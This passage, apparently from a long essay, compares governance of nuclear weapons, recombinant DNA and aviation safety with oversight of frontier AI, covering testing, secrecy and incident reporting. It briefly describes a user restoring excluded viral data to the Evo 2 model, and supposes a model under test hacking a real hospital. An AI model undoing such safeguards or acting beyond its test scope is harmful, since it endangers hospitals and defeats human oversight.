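The Franck Report mainly suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. The United States could then offer to give up such weapons if other countries did the same. It might still use the bomb on Japan later, if the United Nations and the American public approved. The report argued that after a surprise attack on Japan, other countries would struggle to trust an American proposal to ban the weapon, and an arms race would follow.

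Franck's group was too late. The Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war on the bomb, had already concluded on 1 June that the military should use it as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck's group formed after hearing about this. Officials then asked four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, whether a demonstration could work, and they answered that they could think of none that was likely to end the war. Like Franck's group, they denied having any special competence in political or military problems, but they gave the opposite advice. Leaving the decision to scientists would therefore have required choosing which scientists to follow. Those at the Chicago laboratory were also divided. In a July poll of 150 of them, 46% wanted a military demonstration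 in Japan followed by a chance to surrender, and 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective.

Franck's group predicted the arms race well. They thought other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had thought it might take the Soviets twenty years. The scientists predicted public opinion less well. They doubted that Americans would approve of being the first to use the bomb, but in a Gallup poll taken days after the bombing, 85% approved. They also wanted experts to study how to scatter American industry and city-dwellers so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking, which would have been very hard to do in a city like New York. Nobody can say whether the demonstration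 they proposed would have ended the war or prevented the arms race.

### What civilian control meant

After the war, the scientists had more success by lobbying. In October 1945 the War Department's supporters in Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission. Serving military officers could have held its top posts, the president would have had little power over the commission, and scientists who talked carelessly could have gone to prison for years. A House committee held one day of hearings and added a second only after scientists protested. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the bill, partly because they wanted a law quickly.

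Many younger scientists were furious. They went to Washington, taught senators and journalists about nuclear physics, and helped defeat the bill. Their organisation became the Federation of American Scientists, which now wants outsiders to assess how the NSA evaluates AI models. Congress instead passed a bill by Senator Brien McMahon, and Truman signed it in August 1946. The McMahon Act gave control of atomic energy to an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilians, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed.

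The commissioners were civilians, but only one of the first five was a scientist. The scientists got a General Advisory Committee, which could only make recommendations. Congress oversaw the commission through a new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950) of nine senators and nine representatives. The younger scientists had won civilian control, but they lost the argument over secrecy. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress tightened the bill so that information about atomic weapons was automatically secret unless officials released it.

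Some scientists also wanted an international authority. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which Oppenheimer largely drafted, proposed an agency that would run the dangerous activities and leave the rest to nations and private researchers. The plan's supporters thought that outlawing atomic weapons alone offered little hope of security. The United States took a revised version to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

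The comparison with AI is weak here because atomic energy was a state monopoly. The McMahon Act gave the government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb, so the dispute was about which officials should run something the state already had. Frontier AI models, by contrast, belong to the companies that build them. A government that wanted the Atomic Energy Commission's powers over AI would first have to take those powers from the companies, and many of their customers would object.

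### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its atomic bomb, some American physicists and politicians wanted an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission asked its advisers whether to pursue it. Eight of the nine met on 29 and 30 October 1949, with Oppenheimer as chairman, and all eight opposed the effort.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but that only a full test could show whether a design worked. A working bomb could be made as powerful as anyone liked by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. A bomb that an aircraft could carry would devastate hundreds of square miles, and the committee knew of no peaceful uses for the weapon.

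Six members then recommended that the United States never build the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to forgo it only if the Soviet Union promised to do the same. The eight men were probably the best judges in the country of whether the bomb would work, but neither they nor the generals had any special standing to judge whether it was evil.

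The Atomic Energy Commission (1949) told Truman that it normally took full responsibility for decisions about new weapons but could not make the final decision on the hydrogen bomb. Truman asked the commission's chairman, the secretary of state and the secretary of defense to advise him. They met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, and when told that they could, he concluded that the United States had no choice but to go ahead.

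The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviets followed in 1955, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. The advisers had been right about the odds of an American bomb but somewhat complacent about a Soviet one, writing that it was "by no means certain" the Russians would produce one within a decade.

It is harder to say whether their recommendation was right. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York reviewed the report after it was declassified and judged the committee basically correct. He had directed one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, so he was not naturally hostile to such weapons. In the committee's favour, the United States would not have been helpless without the new weapon. In 1952 it also tested an ordinary atomic bomb more than thirty times as powerful as the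 one dropped on Hiroshima.

The physicist Andrei Sakharov, however, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. The committee's majority had allowed for this. They did not expect an American programme to deter the Soviets, and thought that a large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. People still disagree about how dangerous it would have been for the United States to get the hydrogen bomb a few years after the Soviets, which physics doesn't settle.

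Oppenheimer changed his mind after new work by Edward Teller in 1951 made it clear that the hydrogen bomb could be built. Milestone Documents attributes this largely to his belief that the Soviets would eventually make one. That is a reasonable view, but if he thought the bomb was evil in 1949, the discovery that it would work presumably didn't make it less so. His technical doubts seem to have mattered more in 1949 than the language about genocide suggests.

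### Secrecy and the loss of a clearance

The government's scientific advisers had asked it to declassify enough for a public statement about the hydrogen bomb. The public instead learned of the project by accident, when a senator on the Joint Committee mentioned it on television. The advisers' report stayed secret until the 1970s. Voters in 1950 had no way to learn that the advisers had all opposed an all-out effort to build the bomb, and most members of Congress were not much better informed.

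In his 1953 essay "Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process", Robert Dahl thought it scarcely debatable that democracy was not working effectively for atomic policy. In his view, secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that probably mattered to more people than those of any old-fashioned authoritarian ruler. Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) reprints parts of the essay. Dahl also used the example of nuclear weapons in his later case against guardianship.

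Secrecy also made it hard to check the experts. Outside physicists could not point out mistakes in reports they weren't allowed to read, and advisers who lost an argument inside the government could not appeal to anyone outside it. Legislators could get a second opinion only from someone the government had cleared. The eighteen members of the Joint Committee had access, but their chairman, McMahon, was one of the hydrogen bomb's keenest supporters.

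Dahl did not think publishing everything would be enough, however. He wrote that, "secrecy or no", atomic energy presented choices that defied wide popular understanding and control. He conceded that this might be a temporary adjustment by a healthy democracy.

Some of the secrecy was a choice. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Van Buuren (2025) separates the limits that nuclear weapons inevitably place on democracy from those that depend on a country's strategy. A president who has to answer incoming missiles may have only minutes, which is too little time for a legislature to debate. But in 1985 American planners expected to have two or three days to decide on a nuclear first strike after a Soviet attack on Europe, and Truman had three months to decide about the hydrogen bomb. Lack of time didn't justify keeping the question from the public, even if there were reasons to hide the technical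 details.

Oppenheimer had little power as an adviser without official favour. In November 1953 William Borden, formerly the Joint Committee's executive director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and a three-man board heard the case in the spring of 1954. The case was partly about his past Communist friends and relatives and his lies to security officers during the war, but the charges also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The government's lawyer could use secret documents that Oppenheimer's lawyer could not see.

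The security board found J. Robert Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The dissenter, Henry Smyth, was the only scientist on the commission. In 2022 the energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

An adviser who can lose access for giving unwelcome advice has a reason to say what people want to hear. With AI, companies can also put this pressure on the government's testers, because they hold the secrets and can shut the testers out. If a tester at Britain's AI Security Institute annoyed a company by reporting that the hacking model was unsafe, the company could decline to send the institute its next model without having to hold a hearing.

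### Biologists pause their own work

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus to other genes and put the result into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Fredrickson (1991) describes what happened next in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He had a stake in the story because he was running the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it issued its rules for this research.

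By 1973, a new enzyme had made it easy to splice together DNA from different species. Scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. Berg led the committee, which in July 1974 asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiments. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in a cell. The committee also asked NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting.

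Berg's committee had no power to enforce its requests. It asked colleagues to put off experiments that might have made their careers, and they did so until the meeting.

The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the final list of about 150 participants, about 90 of them American. Nearly all were scientists, although the organisers invited a few lawyers to speak. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended.

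Biological weapons were not on the conference agenda. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that people regarded them as largely dealt with because of a recent treaty. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but was secretly expanding its weapons programme. The organisers also set aside the ethics of altering human genes, and asked speakers not to dwell on the benefits of the research. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. Its signatories did not believe molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a way to take part. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

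The participants weren't experts on all of the questions they did discuss. One panel had written a long report on the hazards of altered bacteria. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. They knew how to splice genes, but judging whether a spliced bacterium would spread through a city required knowledge of epidemics.

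On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and suggested that even the secretary of labor might regulate them. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to stand together and show that scientists could finish what they had begun. The organisers stayed up all night writing a statement that allowed most research to resume, with precautions that depended on the risk. At noon the next day Berg called for a show of hands. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of gene splicing, protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording, and about four or five people voted no. A new NIH committee met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

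In June 1976, NIH replaced the provisional rules on gene splicing with full guidelines. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, complained that most of the people who wrote them were already using the technique or planning to. The guidelines didn't bind private industry, and Congress passed none of the several bills it considered to extend them. So the scientists got most of what they had asked for, and NIH came to regulate the research it funded.

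None of the disasters that worried the people who met in 1975 has happened, and NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978. Fredrickson argues that this safety record should not count against them, and he is right, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never occurs. Their neglect of deliberate misuse is harder to excuse, because they knew enough at the time to worry about it.

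### Eight residents of Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for gene-splicing experiments at P3, the third of NIH's four containment levels. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, disliked Harvard so much that he had once proposed turning its main yard into a car park. At a public hearing in June, recorded in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room didn't know their abbreviations. In July the city council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and asked for a board to review them. It later extended the moratorium.

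The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the board. In a letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had rejected two obvious designs. He thought a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral people would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. A panel of scientists made no sense to him either, since the city had a problem only because scientists disagreed, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who hadn't made up their minds.

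He picked nine residents. Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists their names and jobs. The chairman, the city's health commissioner, soon gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. The eight remaining voting members were a structural engineer, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a nun from a Catholic hospital, a university lecturer in environmental policy, a former city councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, who took the chair. None of them had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day, a local newspaper. A modern citizens' assembly would have drawn its members by lottery, and probably wouldn't have included a specialist in infectious diseases.

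The board met for about four months and worked like a jury, but it could also ask for laboratory plans and hire consultants. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. A person can notice weaknesses in the evidence for safety without being able to splice a gene. Sheldon Krimsky, the lecturer on the board, wrote in comments printed with Park and Thacher's article that many assurances of safety rested on analogies or on extrapolation from very little data. Some members also doubted that the results of tests done under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory.

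In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, with a few more precautions than NIH required. The most important was that P3 experiments use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survived outside a laboratory. The board also wanted laboratories to monitor for escaping organisms and the city to set up its own safety committee. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually* (1977), found that the biologists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, were both impressed with the board's work. Meselson's only reservation was that the rule about weakened bacteria was stricter than necessary. Hayes thought the rule would cause researchers little trouble.

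The council made the recommendations law in February, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Even Vellucci voted for them after his proposal for a complete ban failed, though he filed an affidavit saying he still opposed the research. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* describes the law as the first in the United States to regulate gene splicing.

The board's judgement has held up well. A ban would have been a mistake, and the extra rules imposed little burden. The case shows that laypeople can assess a technical risk competently if they have plenty of time and can question scientists on both sides. It doesn't show that they do this better than experts, because the board reached nearly the same conclusion as NIH. The board also gave a reason to involve laypeople that doesn't depend on how accurately they assess risk. Its members wrote that the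 pursuit of knowledge could not justify putting the public at risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

Park and Thacher admired the board but thought it had depended on luck. Cambridge had a sympathetic city manager and an unusual number of dissenting scientists willing to testify against Harvard. The board's task was also limited to public health, so it could say little about what people should use genetic engineering for. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on gene splicing at the time, said bioterrorism got as little attention in Cambridge as it had at Asilomar.

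A city could decide about Harvard's laboratory because the people most at risk lived near it. Even so, councillor Barbara Ackerman warned that scientists who couldn't work in Cambridge would do their research in basements in Belmont, a neighbouring town. A panel in San Francisco that assessed the hacking model would face this problem on a much larger scale, because the hospitals at risk could be anywhere in the world and would not have agreed to anything.

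### Rival memories of Asilomar

People have argued about Asilomar ever since. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) sets out three accounts of the meeting that the historian Luis Campos distinguishes. In the first, it was a model of responsible self-government. In the second, scientists needlessly disrupted their own work. In the third, an exclusive group served its own interests by trying to avoid outside regulation.

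As early as April 1976, the Federation of American Scientists (1976) called the researchers' effort to devise safeguards "wholly admirable". There are good reasons for this praise. Nobody forced Berg to postpone his experiment or his colleagues to observe the pause, and if they had kept quiet, officials might not have heard about the risks until much later.

The scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study how science and democracy affect each other, are more critical. They argue that the scientists at Asilomar turned a broad question about the future of genetic engineering into the narrow one of how to keep organisms inside laboratories, which only scientists seemed qualified to answer. Hurlbut adds that the meeting left a habit of thought in which scientists say what a new technology's risks are and the law follows, so experts have already chosen the questions by the time the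 public has a say.

The evidence supports both accounts, because they are about different things. The scientists readily gave up experiments but were much less willing to share decisions. Even Fredrickson, who is broadly on their side, describes them closing ranks after the lawyers' talks, which closely fits Jasanoff and Hurlbut's criticism. But they couldn't keep the question to themselves for long, and within eighteen months the mayor of Cambridge was asking them to spell out their abbreviations.

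In February 2025, Campos and others brought more than 300 people to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. This time the organisers invited artists, social scientists and policymakers, and put biological weapons and AI on the programme. One working group discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data as a precaution. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had put the viral data back and posted the altered model online. A statement on AI from the meeting proposed screening orders for synthetic DNA in ways that could catch harmful AI-produced designs. It also suggested several levels of access to AI models, based on how dangerous they are, but warned that these would not be enough alone.

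Evo 2 illustrates why AI is harder to contain than bacteria were. A weakened strain of *E. coli* stays largely weak even if someone steals it, but a user with the right data can fill a gap in a model's training.

The other difference is money. *DNA There Is Time to Think* (The Harvard Crimson, 1976) pointed out that the race to build the atomic bomb had left no time for debate, whereas gene splicing could wait. It could wait because in 1974 it was mostly an academic pursuit. Cohen's university was seeking a patent, but the first big gene-splicing company, Genentech, did not yet exist. Every biologist who observed the pause risked losing credit for a discovery. An AI company that pauses can lose customers to a rival every week, and its leaders can also say, as the bomb's builders did, that a hostile country may develop the technology first.

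The organisers of another Asilomar meeting, held in April 2026 on AI and nuclear and biological weapons, took account of this change. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog et al., 2026) calls AI companies "geopolitical actors" and says the companies' legal and financial obligations should put preventing extinction first. More than a hundred experts took part in the discussions, but the principles bind nobody. Berg's colleagues also lacked formal power in 1975, but most American laboratories in their field depended on NIH, which could stop paying for research that broke the rules. AI companies get their money from customers and investors, who mostly want the next model sooner.

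## Knowledge held by institutions and culture rather than individuals

The gene splicers at Asilomar knew too little about epidemics, so they are a good example for the view that expertise belongs in institutions and a shared culture rather than in individuals. This view has three versions. The first is that knowledge is scattered among too many people for any group to collect it. The second is that much of it exists only as practised skill. The third is that knowledge is safe to act on only if other people can check it.

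### Scattered knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never collect all the facts they needed. A shipper knows which boats are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house came on the market this morning. By the time such facts reach a planning board as statistics, they are out of date, or officials have averaged away the details that mattered. Prices avoid this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them know why.

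An AI company may know better than anyone what the hacking model can do, but it doesn't know which hospital has a scanner that crashes whenever someone updates its software. Hayek's argument is a reason to let hospitals decide how to use such a model, instead of having a board in Washington write one rule for all of them. It isn't a reason to put the companies in charge either. Hayek called the delegation of planning to organised industries a "halfway house" that few people like when they see it, and the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning looks a lot like one.

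Hayek granted that well-chosen experts might be best at commanding scientific knowledge, though he added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. Central testers may therefore be the right people to find out whether a model can break into a network. Prices also leave out some harms, such as what a hospital will lose if a criminal buys the hacking model. If courts made the company pay for the hospital's losses, its insurer would have a reason to find out how many hospitals hadn't installed the patch. The price would then reflect some of this scattered knowledge, unless the damage was more than the company and the insurer could pay.

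Governments can also make knowledge less scattered. Jacob Levy (2010), in *Letters Department*, says that the planners described by the political scientist James C. Scott, unlike Hayek's, reshape society until they can understand it, and that they often succeed. A government could, for example, require every hospital to keep a list of its software in a standard format.

### Skill that is hard to write down

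In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi began from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. Most cyclists don't know how they keep their balance. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of every disease and still be unable to diagnose a patient until she has practised at the bedside with a teacher. Knowledge that people show in skilled practice but can't fully put into words is called tacit.

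Institutional knowledge can be expensive to lose, as the American government discovered in the 2000s when it needed more Fogbank, a secret material used in its nuclear warheads. Government auditors reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of how it was made in the 1980s, and that nearly all the people who knew had left. When chemists rebuilt the process, the product came out wrong. They eventually found that a modern cleaning step was removing an impurity the material needed. The original makers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so better notes might not have helped.

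Even if experts can't write down everything they know, somebody has to judge their work. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compared scientists to people doing a huge jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each watching for a piece that fits what the others have just done. No scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, but each can judge the work of neighbours in adjoining fields. These overlaps form chains from astronomy to medicine. Scientific opinion is therefore spread across many scientists, who have authority over one another without anyone above them.

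Similarly, a security researcher can judge a test of the hacking model, a hospital's IT manager can judge whether the researcher's mock network resembles a real one, and a nurse can tell the IT manager that half the ward shares a password. On this view, a government needs people who have tested models, because no manual could replace them, but it has no reason to put one of them in charge.

Polanyi's republic is not a democracy, however. He thought the public could not take part in discovery, and that the aim of steering science towards social benefits was "impossible and indeed nonsensical". In January 1945, the BBC asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell about technical uses of the theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. Seven months later, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Polanyi told this story to show that nobody can plan useful discoveries.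 It is also a good reason not to rely on scientists to foresee the effects of their discoveries.

Scott borrowed the Greek word *mētis* for practical knowledge in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). His best-known example, retold in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), is about eighteenth-century foresters in Prussia and Saxony. Officials wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield, so the foresters replanted with a single species, all the same age and in straight rows. This worked very well for nearly a century. Then growth collapsed, because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and dead wood, and with them the insects and birds that had kept the soil fertile. A government that ranked AI models by a single score for hacking ability could make a similar mistake, because companies would learn to produce models that scored well.

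Scott wasn't against all planning. He thought the worst disasters required four things together: officials who simplify society, extreme faith in scientific planning, an authoritarian state, and a population too weak to resist. The last two are usually absent when an elected government regulates AI. He also thought large companies simplify as ruthlessly as states do, because they need simplification to be profitable. Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world* applies this to Facebook, comparing the site's thin, measurable version of friendship to Brasília, the planned capital of Brazil.

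When knowledge stays local, powerful people can also abuse others without the government finding out. In Cato Unbound's *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), the economist Brad DeLong gives the example of Flavius Apion, a landlord whose thugs beat up tenants who displeased him. The emperor Justinian could do little about it, partly because Apion also ran the imperial bureaucracy. A government that doesn't know what happens in the countryside can't protect tenants from their landlord, and the same is true of AI companies and the public if the government doesn't know what the companies are doing.

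### Lippmann and Dewey

The journalist Walter Lippmann thought the modern world had become too complicated for voters to know much about it. Bernard, following the scholar Michael Schudson, says people often misread him as an advocate of rule by experts. In *Public Opinion* (1922), Lippmann wanted experts to find the facts and stay out of the decision, because an expert who cares too much about the outcome "begins to see what he wishes to see". He pointed out that infant deaths often fell after officials published tables of them, because voters and city governments had not known about the deaths before.

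Lippmann proposed a research bureau for each department of the American government. Its staff would have jobs for life, long-term funding, and a right to examine any paper and question any official. He thought that anyone who could cut off a bureau's money, dismiss its staff or deny it access to files would control it. By that standard Britain's AI Security Institute is weak, because AI companies can withhold information from it.

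The philosopher John Dewey replied in lectures in 1926. He agreed that experts should discover and publish facts rather than make policy, but he thought the public had knowledge that experts lacked, just as only the person wearing a shoe knows where it pinches, though a shoemaker may know best how to fix it. He argued that experts who became a separate class would lose touch with the needs they were supposed to serve. Ordinary people would have to judge what the experts' findings meant for them, but would not have to carry out the investigations themselves.

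For AI, Lippmann's ideas lead to independent testers with guaranteed access, and Dewey's lead to published results that patients and hospitals can debate. Dewey's version of the claim about shared knowledge is the most robust because it would apply even if one researcher knew everything relevant, since nobody else could tell that she did without being able to check. But publishing the details of how an AI model hacks into hospitals would help criminals, so outsiders who can keep those details secret have to do some of the checking.

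### Weyl and Alexander on technocracy

The economist Glen Weyl criticises technocracy in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (Weyl, 2019), and the criticism partly applies to his own work designing auctions and voting systems. He defines technocracy as the view that experts trained in formal methods should run most policy, while the public judges only the final results. He argues that every formal system leaves out something important, and that its designers can't know in advance what that is because they come from a narrow part of society. If the public can judge only results, it can't object until the omission has caused a disaster.

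One of Weyl's examples is the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s. Soviet leaders treated people who warned that they were taking too much grain as enemies, so the warnings stopped and millions starved. Weyl says most historical accounts don't suggest the leaders intended the deaths, but historians disagree fiercely about this. Another example is the sudden introduction of capitalism in Russia. A few Harvard economists helped design it with little public input, and it made a handful of oligarchs very rich.

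His remedy, which he calls legibility, is that outsiders should be able to understand a design well enough to notice what it leaves out, even if that makes the design somewhat less efficient. He thinks AI alignment researchers have overlooked this. In his view, asking how to make an extremely powerful AI good is like asking how to get a brilliant dictator to serve the public, when most democrats would rather not have a dictator. He wants institutions that prevent any small group, or any AI, from holding so much power.

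Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Weyl in early 2021 with *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He complained that critics of technocracy always cite the same few failures, and offered other cases, including compulsory vaccination, court-ordered school desegregation and the interstate highways. Officials or judges imposed all three despite popular protest, and he thinks they were good decisions. He also argued that the designer of Brasília barely fit Weyl's definition of a technocrat, since he never built a trial village to test his ideas.

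Alexander then argued that fixed rules are often better than human judgement. In the 1920s American colleges stopped relying on test scores and began to assess the whole applicant, because the scores were letting in more Jews than the colleges wanted. A formula can also be biased, but only crudely, and everyone can inspect it. Simple formulas have often outperformed doctors. When the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis in 1965, it was right 70% of the time, while the best of 29 clinicians was right 67% of the time. Alexander added that doctors who are allowed to overrule a formula usually do worse than the formula alone. He skipped Weyl's section on AI, saying it was kinder to do so.

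In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he had not understood the "rationalists", the online community interested in reasoning and AI risk to which Alexander belongs. But he objected that school desegregation followed decades of activism, and that Taiwan had handled the pandemic best with the help of a digital minister, Audrey Tang, whom Silicon Valley's rationalists had repelled. He said he had nothing against formal mechanisms and had designed them his whole career, but he wanted their designers to justify them to people who think differently. He suspected that calling something a "mechanism" was a way to avoid doing so.

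Weyl is right about desegregation. Strange Loop Canon's *On Scott contra Weyl* adds that desegregation was a decision about equality and didn't come from a cost-benefit analysis. Vaccination is a much better example for Alexander, and Weyl's reply doesn't mention it.

Alexander's point about formulas also holds up, within limits. A review of 136 studies in 2000 found that clinicians clearly beat formulas in only eight. But these studies covered predictions that people make repeatedly and can later check. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who started this line of research, described the exception. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Nobody has released enough frontier models to have a reliable formula for when to release one, and every release will involve a few unusual facts that a formula doesn't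 account for.

Alexander's defence of rules helps Weyl, because outsiders can inspect a published formula. If a rule says that a company must withhold any model that breaks into a mock hospital in more than 10% of trials, a real hospital can object to the 10% threshold or to the mock hospital. It would struggle to challenge a panel's unexplained verdict. So both have reason to want published rules and a way for people to report what the rules have missed.

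Weyl's criticism of alignment researchers is about half right. The *Response to Glen Weyl on Technocracy and the Rationalist Community* points out that many of them already try to make AI systems understandable, and argues that solving alignment would make legibility unnecessary because the system would have the goals its makers gave it. People outside the company, however, would still want to know what those goals were and whether the makers had succeeded. A method that lets twenty specialists read part of a model helps those specialists, but Dewey's public still has to take their word for what it shows. Weyl's comparison with a dictator doesn't make alignment research pointless, though, because a model that ignores its instructions could do a lot of damage to a hospital even if it didn't govern anyone.

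The practical advice is the weakest part of Weyl's essay. Alexander asks whether regulators should put a suggestion box outside their office, and says that in San Francisco, consulting neighbours about new housing mostly prevents it from being built. The *Response* has better ideas, such as paying bounties for the best criticism of a design and testing the design on a small scale first.

Sometimes it takes very little to make a danger recognizable to people without expert knowledge. In 1937 a gas leak blew up a school in New London, Texas, killing nearly 300 pupils and teachers. Natural gas has no smell, so nobody had noticed the leak. Texas then required gas companies to add a smell, and since then people have been able to detect a leak without knowing any chemistry.

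### Reviewers, licences and records

The same explosion led Texas to license engineers. To get a licence, an engineer normally has to pass exams and spend years working under someone experienced, which is how tacit skill gets passed on. Similarly, in Plato's *Laws*, each member of the highest council brings a younger colleague. A licence also gives an engineer a reason to refuse to approve an unsafe building, because she may lose the right to practise if she approves it. An employer who fires her for refusing has to find another licensed engineer who will sign.

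Nobody needs a licence to train or test a frontier model. Licensing might make it easier for a tester to refuse to sign a misleading report, but it would also keep useful people out of the field, and any licensing exam would go out of date almost immediately.

In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers in the field to look for mistakes in a paper before publishing it. Reviewers catch errors that an author attached to the idea would miss, but they rarely repeat the experiments, and they often disagree. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, a leading AI conference now called NeurIPS, had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about a quarter of them, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Passing peer review is therefore some evidence that a result is sound, but a government should want somebody to rerun the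 tests before it relies on the result. AI companies also publish much of their safety research on their own websites without peer review.

Shared records let an institution notice things that none of its members would. Suppose each hospital has a certain kind of near miss with AI once every 20 years on average, and people need two cases to see a pattern. A hospital that relies on its own experience will need about 40 years, and by then the staff who saw the first case will have retired. If 20 hospitals pool their reports, they will need about two years.

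### How aviation learns from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood the controller's clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

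In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, started a system for reporting mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes a mistake can describe it to NASA. Experienced aviation staff read the report, phone the sender if they have questions, and then remove the names. They send warnings to anyone who could fix the problem, publish a monthly newsletter, and put reports in a database that anyone can search.

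If the FAA learns of a reported mistake from another source, it normally doesn't penalize the person who reported it, provided that they sent the report within ten days, didn't make the mistake on purpose, and have had no recent violations. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

NASA can't order anyone to do anything, and the FAA, which can, doesn't learn who sent the reports. This is close to Lippmann's separation of the people who investigate from the people who act, although the FAA funds the arrangement, which he would have disliked.

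Parts of an incident-reporting system exist for AI. As passed in 2025, California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Volunteers also run the AI Incident Database, which was partly inspired by aviation and mostly collects cases already reported in the press.

| Aviation | AI, under SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|
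| People report near misses | Most of the reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm |
| People who admit an honest mistake usually avoid a penalty | Employees who report dangers at their company have protection, but there is no similar deal for people who report their own mistakes |
| A neutral body reads the reports and removes names | A state office receives reports from the companies |
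| Anyone can search the reports | The office publishes an anonymous summary once a year |

Suppose a tester forgets to disconnect a simulated hospital from the internet, and the AI model she is testing hacks into a real hospital without hurting anyone. Her company would probably not have to report this under SB 53, and its lawyers might prefer that it didn't. A rival could then make the same mistake a month later, much as TWA repeated another airline's mistake. The AI industry could copy aviation's solution fairly easily, because the most important parts are a neutral body to receive reports and a promise not to punish honest mistakes, and neither requires anyone to understand how the model works.

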